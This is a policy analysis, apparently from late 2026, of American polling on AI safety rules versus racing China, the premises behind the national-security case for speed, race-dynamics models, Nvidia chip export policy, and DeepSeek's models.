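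As Landymore describes it, the question about a pause did not mention a rival. Support still fell just short of a majority, so fear of China cannot be the only reason respondents were divided over slowing down. Some people evidently see a risk but still want the benefits, or doubt that a pause would help. Others may think the risk is real but small. Only 17% of respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, while 22% saw little or no risk.

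Trump voters were somewhat less likely than Harris voters to see at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (60% compared with 70%). In both groups, fewer people supported a pause than saw this danger, with a gap of 16 points among Trump voters and 12 among Harris voters.

*Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*, a May 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, was more favourable to the racing argument. The project is a conservative polling effort linked to the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich. It told 2,000 registered voters that slowing AI development in the United States could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. China becoming the leader was the greater risk for 43%, and rapid development at home was for 36%. About a fifth did not know. Republicans chose China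 by 47% to 35%, while Democrats chose rapid development by 41% to 37%.

That question, though, is about which danger is greater, not what the government should do. Someone can fear a Chinese lead more than American haste and still want limits on both. The same poll asked about limits directly, before and after it raised the subject of China.

### Why the answers differ

The table compares the main questions. The last column gives the share of people who chose the cautious option, excluding those who were unsure, because some pollsters offered a "don't know" answer and others did not.

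| Poll | Cautious option | Option for speed or the lead | Result | Cautious share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% | 90% |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Careful approach, to manage risks to the US | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% | 80% |
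| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review advanced models for serious risks before release | No new review requirements, help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% | 78% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, before mentioning China | Put limits on AI development | Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | 66% to 19% | 78% |
| The same poll, after mentioning China | The same | The same | 50% to 33% | 60% |
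| Change Research, April 2026, in Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Protecting the lead over stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules | – |
| Politico, September 2026, in Goddard | Slow down to reduce the risk to humanity | Avoid falling behind | Split | – |

Mentioning China seems to sway voters less than explaining how caution could help China. A Fox News poll mentioned China, and four in five voters still favored caution. The New Majority poll first asked voters to consider that slowing down could put the Chinese Communist Party in the lead, and only three in five of those with an opinion then wanted limits.

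Support also depends on the policy proposed. Change Research found a majority for stricter rules even at the risk of a Chinese lead, while Politico's respondents were split over slowing down. One possible reason is that many people may expect rules, such as inspections or security standards, to cause little delay, whereas delay is the purpose of a slowdown. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two polls also differed in date, sample and wording. The AI Policy Institute's poll supports it. Voters preferred mandatory guardrails to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, though they also preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

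Wording can change the results substantially even when a question doesn't mention China. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% when the institute asked about it in eight ways. Support was lowest for government safety testing, which respondents were asked about after reading critics' warning that it could slow American AI development. Support was highest when the choice was between guardrails and no regulation, though almost nobody in Congress or the industry proposes no regulation at all.

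Respondents have to guess how much speed the country would lose and how likely China would be to benefit, because none of the questions includes this information. "Slower" could describe a rule that delays a new model by two weeks or one that delays it by two years. Supporters of racing can reasonably object that many respondents would underestimate the sacrifice. Supporters of rules can object that including a warning about Chinese leadership in a question makes a disputed prediction sound like a known consequence.

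#### Who paid for the polls

The AI Policy Institute wants caution and found large majorities for it in a sample from opt-in panels. America's New Majority Project wanted to see whether the Chinese threat would change people's minds, and found that it did. Results that went against a sponsor's likely interests deserve more weight. SCSP exists to help the United States compete, yet its survey with Gallup found the most lopsided majority for safety rules. Even after the New Majority poll gave voters several reasons to distrust China, half still wanted limits and only a third wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

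Fox News, Politico and other news organisations have a less obvious stake in the answers, although they benefit from a striking headline. In their polls, too, most voters favour careful development, but voters are divided over a slowdown that might lose the US its lead.

No version of the trade-off, except possibly Politico's, produced a majority for putting speed or the lead first. The polls provide much less support for the stronger claim that Americans would knowingly accept second place. The best evidence for that claim is the majority in Change Research's poll, but its question presented losing the lead only as a possibility.

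### How much the mention of a rival changes

The New Majority poll asked the same voters about the pace of AI development twice, before and after mentioning China. At first, 66% wanted limits on development and 19% wanted it to go as quickly as possible. Voters then answered the question about which risk was greater and another about whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement. When they were asked the first question again, support for limits was 16 points lower and support for speed was 14 points higher. A better test of the effect of mentioning China would divide people into two groups at random, mention China to only one, and ask both the same question.

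This design has no control group, so the shift may not equal the effect of mentioning China alone. Some voters might have changed their answers because the pollster asked again and seemed to expect something different. Others might have repeated their first answer to appear consistent, which would make the measured shift too small. The poll also didn't present the case for caution between the two questions, though people would hear it in everyday politics.

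Gallup found a shift of similar size on military AI, reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Among U.S. adults, 39% supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Weapons are a special case because their usefulness depends heavily on whether an enemy has them, but the result still shows that a rival's actions can turn a minority position into a majority one.

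GovAI ran a randomised experiment for its 2019 report. Every respondent read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. One group then went straight to the questions, while three others were told that they would read a short news article:

- In one article, a senior official of the National Security Council argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
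- Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- The last gave a similar warning from Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* confirms that respondents had an equal chance of being in each group. All respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

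The official's argument for staying ahead had little effect on either answer. Only Musk's warning clearly changed one, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. Hawking's warning also mentioned catastrophic war but had no comparable effect, so the result may depend on the speaker or the exact message, and it is weak evidence about public opinion in general.

Even the experiment's control group had read about an arms race with China, so GovAI measured how an additional argument affects people who already have the race in mind, not how people respond when China first comes up. The official's article may have done little because the introduction had already made its main point. That would fit with the larger shift in the New Majority poll, where voters gave their first answer before China was mentioned.

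People in the experiment mostly did not see military investment and cooperation as alternatives. On average they weakly agreed with both, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other. The group that read Musk's warning was more likely to see them as alternatives.

### Agreements with other countries

If China and the United States both slowed down, neither would have to fall behind. An agreement to do so, if both sides kept it, would remove much of the conflict between slowing down and staying ahead that trade-off questions are based on. Americans like the idea of working with allies but have much less confidence in Beijing.

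Gallup found in 2025 that 42% of adults wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% on its own. Fewer Republicans than Democrats favored the broad coalition (30% to 58%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to develop AI alone.

Shared regulation is more divisive. In May 2026, Fox News found voters almost evenly split on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it in favour of independent action (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

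The AI Policy Institute found more support a month later, even though its question included the objection that adversaries like China would carry on without restrictions. Among likely voters, 55% supported shared safety standards and 26% opposed them, while Republicans favoured them by 49% to 33%. The question compared the standards to existing agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and the argument it attributed to supporters mentioned coordinating with allies. Both features probably made the proposal more attractive to Republicans than the bare choice Fox News offered.

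Most Republican voters support a deal with China on AI if Trump dictates the terms. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters about an agreement with China in which Trump would "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows 77% in support and 9% opposed. In the question's wording, America would set the global standard, with no mention of concessions in return, so the result is weak evidence of support for a deal that restricted both countries.

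Distrust of China would be an obstacle to any such deal. In the New Majority poll, 74% of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. Voters who expect China to cheat may think the US would fall behind even under an agreement to slow down.

The Chinese public seems open to regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in seven countries, found the highest support for regulation in China, Britain and the United States. But Chinese citizens have little power over what their government does, and those who support regulation may still not want China to fall behind the United States.

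### Age and party

Older Americans tend to be more cautious about AI than younger ones, but the difference shrinks or reverses when the question is about China. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, which presented staying ahead of countries like China as the benefit of speed, voters under 30 were more cautious than the oldest voters.

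The New Majority poll measured the change within a single questionnaire. Before the questions about China, 73% of baby boomers and older voters wanted limits on AI development, compared with 55% of Generation Z. After those questions, support for limits had fallen 21 points among the older voters, to 52%, and 2 points among Generation Z, to 53%.

Distrust of China may be one reason. In the same poll, 89% of the oldest voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement, compared with 30% of Generation Z. Some of that gap may come from young people answering the online survey carelessly. But Pew found a similar age pattern in a random sample, in which 56% of people aged 65 and over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of adults under 30. RAND also found that older people tended to attach more importance to leadership.

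Young adults are therefore the least likely to respond to the racing argument. Older people vote at higher rates, which gives politicians a reason to keep making the argument.

Republicans care more than Democrats about leading in AI, by 54% to 34% in Pew's survey. They are also somewhat less willing to put safety rules before speed, though most still do. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 62% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats chose safety review over helping companies move quickly.

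Republicans and Democrats may have moved apart on this question, as they have on the pace of AI. In 2024, they gave almost identical answers to the AI Policy Institute, and to the New Majority poll both before and after it mentioned China. In the later polls, the gaps between the parties were 9 and 12 points. The questions were different, though, so wording could explain part of the apparent trend.

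Republican officials disagree about how much oversight AI companies need. ARI asked Republican voters to choose between David Sacks's statement, "We've got to let the private sector cook," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's, "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." Voters preferred Bessent's by 71% to 12%. The margin is probably inflated, since few people would choose a slogan over a promise of safety. But both men had served under Trump, so voters could choose safety without siding against the president. Supporting a slowdown would mean siding against him, since he has publicly rejected the idea.

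## The national-security argument for speed, premise by premise

American officials and their advisers have been developing the racing argument since at least 2021. It began as a case for more public spending. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its *Final Report* (2021) that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and aimed to overtake the United States within a decade. The commissioners wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. They also wanted Washington to seek promises from Beijing and Moscow that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so they evidently thought the United States could compete with China and still make agreements with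 it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher could plausibly arrive by 2027 and would then speed up its own development. A lead of a year or two might therefore bring a military advantage as large as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He also argued that a comfortable lead would let a country spend some months making superintelligence safe, which it could not do with a rival close behind.

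In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at all kinds of thinking. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, because it began as a race against a German atomic bomb programme that turned out to have made little progress. The commission has not softened its view since, writing in *Two Loops* (2026) that the contest over AI "will shape the global balance of power for decades".

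Under President Trump, the argument also became a case against regulation. JD Vance presented it at a summit in Paris in February 2025, in the first major policy speech of his vice-presidency. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and protecting workers. Vance also accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

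Five months later the administration turned these priorities into a programme. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It calls for freeing companies from "bureaucratic red tape" and for agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding. But it also tells officials to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons development, so the administration objected to "onerous" regulation, not to all government scrutiny.

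The argument that the United States should not slow AI development depends on five premises. The first is that AI capability turns into military and economic power. The second is that the American lead is small enough to lose. The third is that rules or a slowdown would erase much of that lead, and the fourth is that China would keep going if America slowed. The fifth is that falling behind would be worse than the dangers of haste. Someone who rejects only one of these premises can still favour more caution.

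### AI capability becomes military and economic power

Cybersecurity provides the clearest evidence for this premise. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview proved that AI now matters to national strategy, because models like it could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. A government that had such a model months before its rival could look for weaknesses in the rival's networks before anyone there knew to repair them. Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells these models, but the break-ins that several AI companies disclosed in 2026 support his point about hacking.

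It is harder to show that a better model brings power in general. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks whether a given advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it and whether it will outlast the next model release. Even a country with a leading model has to find minerals, build factories and train engineers to produce drones, and organise units to fly them. China is strong in manufacturing. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

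History gives some support to this objection. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that in past industrial revolutions, countries gained more from spreading new general-purpose technologies widely through their economies than from inventing them first. The White House partly agrees. Its plan describes slow adoption by large organisations as the bottleneck and lists distrust of AI as one of the causes. If so, public distrust is an obstacle to winning the race, and safety rules that made hospitals or banks more willing to use AI could help the United States compete.

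Aschenbrenner would answer that, unlike electricity or the steam engine, AI can help invent its successors, so a short lead could grow instead of fading. That could make Ding's cases a poor guide. It would also strengthen the argument for racing considerably, although safety researchers most fear losing control of AI that speeds up its own development.

### The lead is small and can be lost

Estimates of the US lead depend on what researchers compare. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into an index of model capability and uses it to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Stanford University's annual AI Index compares scores directly. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes the Stanford index's finding that the performance gap "has effectively closed".

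*China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, with Nvidia, the American market leader. It forecasts the total computing power of the AI chips each company will produce.

| What the estimate compares | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, since 2023 | China behind by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
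| Best open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | Open-weight models behind by 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Scores of the best models, March 2026 | United States ahead by 2.7% | Stanford, in Business Today |
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China | Stanford, in The Next Web |
| Number of data centres | More than ten times as many in the United States | Bauschard |
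| Computing power of AI chips made in 2026 | Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia | McGuire's forecast |

Gaps of several months and 2.7% can both be accurate, because a small improvement in a score may take months. The two groups do disagree about who has led. Stanford reports that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025, but on Epoch AI's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The open-weight figure matters because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

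None of this shows how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had what the follower has now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level). Epoch's seven months is a backward-looking figure. The forward-looking gap could be longer, because Chinese companies have much less computing power, or shorter, because copying a known method is easier than discovering it.

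The premise is therefore sound for models and much weaker for computing power. The difference matters for policy because the United States can defend a lead in chips through export controls, without making its own AI companies move faster. Few Americans think the country leads, but the public and its leaders have misjudged a rival before. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead.

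### Rules or a slowdown would cost much of the lead

Vance told the Paris summit that a new industrial revolution would never happen "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary" (quoted in VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). Regulation can also favour big companies, which can afford the lawyers, over the start-ups that might make the next advance. A company might tolerate a two-week federal test, but having to meet different testing rules in fifty states would be a serious burden.

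Some rules would use up much more of the American lead than others. If the lead is seven months, or about 213 days, a safety test that delayed each release by two weeks would use up about 7% of it (14/213). A six-month pause that China ignored would use up about 86%. Testing delays would not add up from one model to the next, as long as companies could train new models while they waited. Testing would use up more of the lead if the rule also stopped companies from using untested models in their own research.

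Amodei's proposal falls near the low end of this range. He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The government could then block a release, much as aviation regulators must approve aircraft before they carry passengers. Amodei also supports export controls on chips, which would protect the lead while companies complied.

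Even a real slowdown might shrink the American lead by less than a month for each month of delay. Chinese companies learn from American products and publications, and some train their models on the outputs of American ones, so they would have less to copy if American companies advanced more slowly. This effect would weaken as Chinese companies caught up, because they would then have to do more of the research themselves, which they have shown they can do.

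Nobody has a good measurement of how much a law like Amodei's would slow AI development. The premise is convincing for a long pause by the United States alone, but supporters of the racing argument have not shown that it applies to safety testing. Voters seem to make a similar distinction, since they support safety rules by large margins but are divided over slowing down if that could mean falling behind.

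### China would not slow down in return

Vance relied on this premise in May 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States might pause development if AI became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and leave Americans subject to its AI.

There are reasons to expect that China would keep racing even if the United States slowed down. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China might also agree to slow down and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

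But it isn't clear that Beijing is in the race that American officials describe. In written testimony to a House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, education and government, and do not aim for AGI. If that is right, a slowdown at the frontier might barely affect Beijing's plans, and it could agree to one more easily than many Americans assume. It would have less reason to agree to limits on how widely it uses AI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do say they are pursuing AGI, so the government's priorities alone don't determine whether China is racing toward it.

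China has been willing to sign general statements. At the summit where Vance spoke, more than 60 countries, including China but not the United States, endorsed a declaration on responsible AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The declaration was not binding, so China's endorsement is weak evidence of what Beijing would do under a treaty with real limits.

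A treaty would need inspections. Despite decades of hostility, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, let each other's inspectors in, and destroyed more than 2,600 of them. For AI, inspectors could count chips and visit large data centres, which are hard to hide. They would find it much harder to detect a better training method that lets a laboratory do more with the same chips. China's behaviour without an agreement is weak evidence of whether it would keep one that let it verify American compliance too.

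### Falling behind is worse than the dangers of haste

Someone could accept the earlier premises and still favor caution, because an AI disaster might be worse than finishing second to China. The usual reply is that American restraint would not prevent a disaster if Chinese companies built the same systems with less care, and Americans would then face both dangers. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, also thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger democracies.

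That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that American haste adds little to the total danger. The United States is usually the first to build the most capable models, so it is often the first to run their risks. The administration admits in its plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" today (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). An accident with a system that nobody can control would also harm the country that built it first.

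No one can confidently measure the chance of such a disaster or the harm of coming second, but we can still use simple numbers to see which assumptions matter.

### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Two countries each choose whether to race or go carefully. Leading is worth 10 to a country, parity 7 and trailing 2. The chance of a disaster that hurts both is 1% if both are careful, 6% if one races and 15% if both do. A country's expected result is the value of its position minus the chance of disaster times the harm the disaster would do to it.

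| | Both careful | It races, rival careful | It is careful, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of position | 7 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 6% | 6% | 15% |
| Result if disaster costs 20 | 7 − 0.2 = 6.8 | 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| Result if disaster costs 100 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 7 − 15 = −8 |

Suppose first that a disaster counts as a loss of 20. If its rival is careful, a country gets 8.8 by racing and 6.8 by being careful. If its rival races, it gets 4 by racing and 0.8 by being careful. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4, though each would have got 6.8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and many supporters of racing have this situation in mind. One country's restraint achieves nothing here, but an agreement that both could enforce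 would leave both better off.

If the loss from a disaster is set at 100, a country does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 6 instead of 4 if the rival is careful, and −4 instead of −8 if the rival races. The country should therefore hold back even if it is certain its rival will race, so the decision would no longer depend on China's intentions.

Whether racing is the better choice depends on D, the harm a disaster would cause. Against a careful rival, racing is better if 10 − 0.06D > 7 − 0.01D, which means D must be below 60. Against a racing rival, it is better if 7 − 0.15D > 2 − 0.06D, which means D must be below about 55.6.

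The result also depends heavily on how much joining the race adds to the risk. In the example, joining a race that the rival has already started raises the chance of disaster from 6% to 15%. If joining raised it only to 7%, care would not be the better reply to a racing rival until the loss from disaster reached 500. A supporter of racing who believes China will build dangerous systems anyway is in effect arguing that the increase is this small.

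The other assumption is that trailing is tolerable. Suppose instead that trailing means domination by the rival and is worth −10 rather than 2, while the loss from disaster stays at 100. A country that is careful while its rival races then gets −10 − 6 = −16, which is worse than the −8 it would get by racing. But if the rival is careful, being careful is still better than racing, by 6 to 4. Each country would now prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only because it feared that the other was about to.

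### The critics and their opponents

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers on the long-term risks of AI, built a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a transformative AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and risk-taking finishes first, and a disaster is more likely the less safety it kept. The danger rises with enmity, which is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe success than its own. Teams that don't mind who wins take every precaution. More teams can also increase the danger, particularly when risk-taking helps a team more than skill does.

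In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a reason to cut corners that it might not otherwise have. Constant reports on the gap between the United States and China could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if they are accurate. The result does not count against treaty inspections, since the teams in the model have no agreement to enforce.

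The model assumes a single finish line and a winner who takes everything. Real companies overtake one another every few months, and nobody knows whether such a finish line exists. Supporters of racing can add that enmity is more than an attitude Americans could choose to drop. If life under Chinese dominance would really be much worse, they are right to value winning so highly, and the model only describes the harm that may result from racing.

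In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of an actual race and of one side winning it. Talk of a race can create the insecurity that starts one and make it harder for governments to cooperate. A real race encourages developers to neglect safety, and victory would concentrate power in the winner's hands. They suggested instead presenting AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

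This argument was more persuasive before October 2022, when the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips. Both governments now act as rivals, so changing the language would leave many of the reasons for distrust in place. There is also little evidence that such rhetoric changes public opinion. In GovAI's experiment, an official's argument for staying ahead of China barely changed respondents' answers, although all of them had already read about an arms race. Such rhetoric may have more influence on officials, whom the experiment didn't study.

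*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the premises of the case for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that saw the United States approaching it would have a strong reason to attack first. Losing control of such a powerful technology would also be catastrophic, and a government or company that kept control would have enough power to threaten democracy at home. The paper concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will hold back too.

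The weak point in this argument is the step from wanting an agreement to getting one. A government might share Katzke and Futerman's fears and still race, because it doubts it could detect cheating, or because it thinks control is solvable and its rival is less likely to solve it. But their argument shows that claims about the enormous power of superintelligence don't support only the case for racing, because the more powerful someone expects the technology to be, the more seriously they have to take war and loss of control.

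Eric Schmidt is a surprising critic because he chaired the 2021 commission. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. They expected China to sabotage an American bid for dominance, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and the United States to do the same to China. They called this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still wanted the United States to compete by making its own chips and drones, while keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous users.

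The threat of sabotage deters only if a country can notice its rival's bid in time and stop it. AI progress is gradual, so there may be no obvious moment to act, and developers could spread their work across many sites. Supporters of racing could also take the threat as a reason to build better-protected data centres faster. Bauschard cites a related warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that fear of such escalation would restrain both sides, but it could also lead one to miscalculate.

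### Chip exports as a test of consistency

If a small lead over China is important enough to rule out a slowdown at home, the government should be very reluctant to sell China the means to catch up. The White House accepted this in the Action Plan, which describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security", but American policy has been less consistent.

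The Biden administration restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions that the rules allowed, and officials tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, the latest of these versions, but that summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it also permitted the H200, a much more powerful chip, though not the most advanced. Shipments would pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

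A January 2026 rule let officials consider each application to export Nvidia's H200 chips on its merits instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May they had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) attributes these figures to a House committee. The Pentagon has linked some of these companies to the Chinese military, including Alibaba, which was approved for 75,000 chips, and Tencent, which was approved for 150,000.

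Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The approvals covered more than four times as many chips, and each H200 is more powerful than Huawei's chips at the time. Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

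Deliveries lagged behind approvals. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Sales then grew to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, far fewer than officials had approved but enough for a large data centre.

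#### The case for selling

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the strategic case for selling chips to China, which is that Chinese developers who build their software for American chips will keep depending on a supplier that Washington controls. If they cannot buy those chips, their money and effort will go to Huawei, which will improve faster and may eventually compete with Nvidia around the world. Sales also help pay for the next generation of American chips, and the H200 is already a generation old.

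This defence would be stronger if Huawei were short of customers. In 2025 Kessler expected Chinese companies to buy most or all of the chips Huawei made, so its sales seemed to be limited mainly by how many it could make. American chips would then add to China's computing power without replacing many Chinese ones. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to become independent of American suppliers, and it is unlikely to abandon that goal just because they can buy from Nvidia for now.

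The defence of chip sales also conflicts with the argument against safety rules. The defence rests on the view that AI is a long commercial contest, in which it is worth letting China advance somewhat faster to keep it dependent. The argument against rules assumes that a delay of weeks or months is dangerous. If months are decisive, selling China hundreds of thousands of powerful chips is a serious mistake. Otherwise, the United States has time to test its models before release. An official could resolve the conflict by showing that the sales speed up American companies more than Chinese ones, but the published defences don't establish that.

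#### The position in December 2026

The Commerce Department tightened the controls in November with a rule that stops companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad to train advanced models. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The next day Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, despite the approvals it already had. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

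Congress wanted tighter export controls. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes three export-control measures, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (9 December 2026). One would, for at least 18 months, bar sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Officials could still license the H200 case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A year earlier, the White House had backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a milder measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones.

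The change brings policy closer to what most of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll wanted, which was to put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies ahead of developers' freedom to innovate. But there is little sign that polls caused it. The bills had been in development for months, and The Business Times attributes lawmakers' decision to back them to new criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with the controls. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

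## DeepSeek and the use of Chinese AI models in America

In early 2025, worry about personal data and the argument for racing China both supported restricting DeepSeek, because it was a Chinese company collecting the data. The two usually conflict, since officials can cite the race with China as a reason not to impose the restraints on AI companies that Americans worried about their data have reason to want.

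DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. By 28 January, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded in both Apple's and Google's US stores.

### What was new and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released a month earlier. V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, meaning that it contains many groups of parameters and uses only a few of them at a time. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives the total as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a word or part of one). A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

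6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If all 671 billion parameters were active, the figure would be about 18 times as high. Others invented this design, but DeepSeek made it work unusually cheaply in such a large model.

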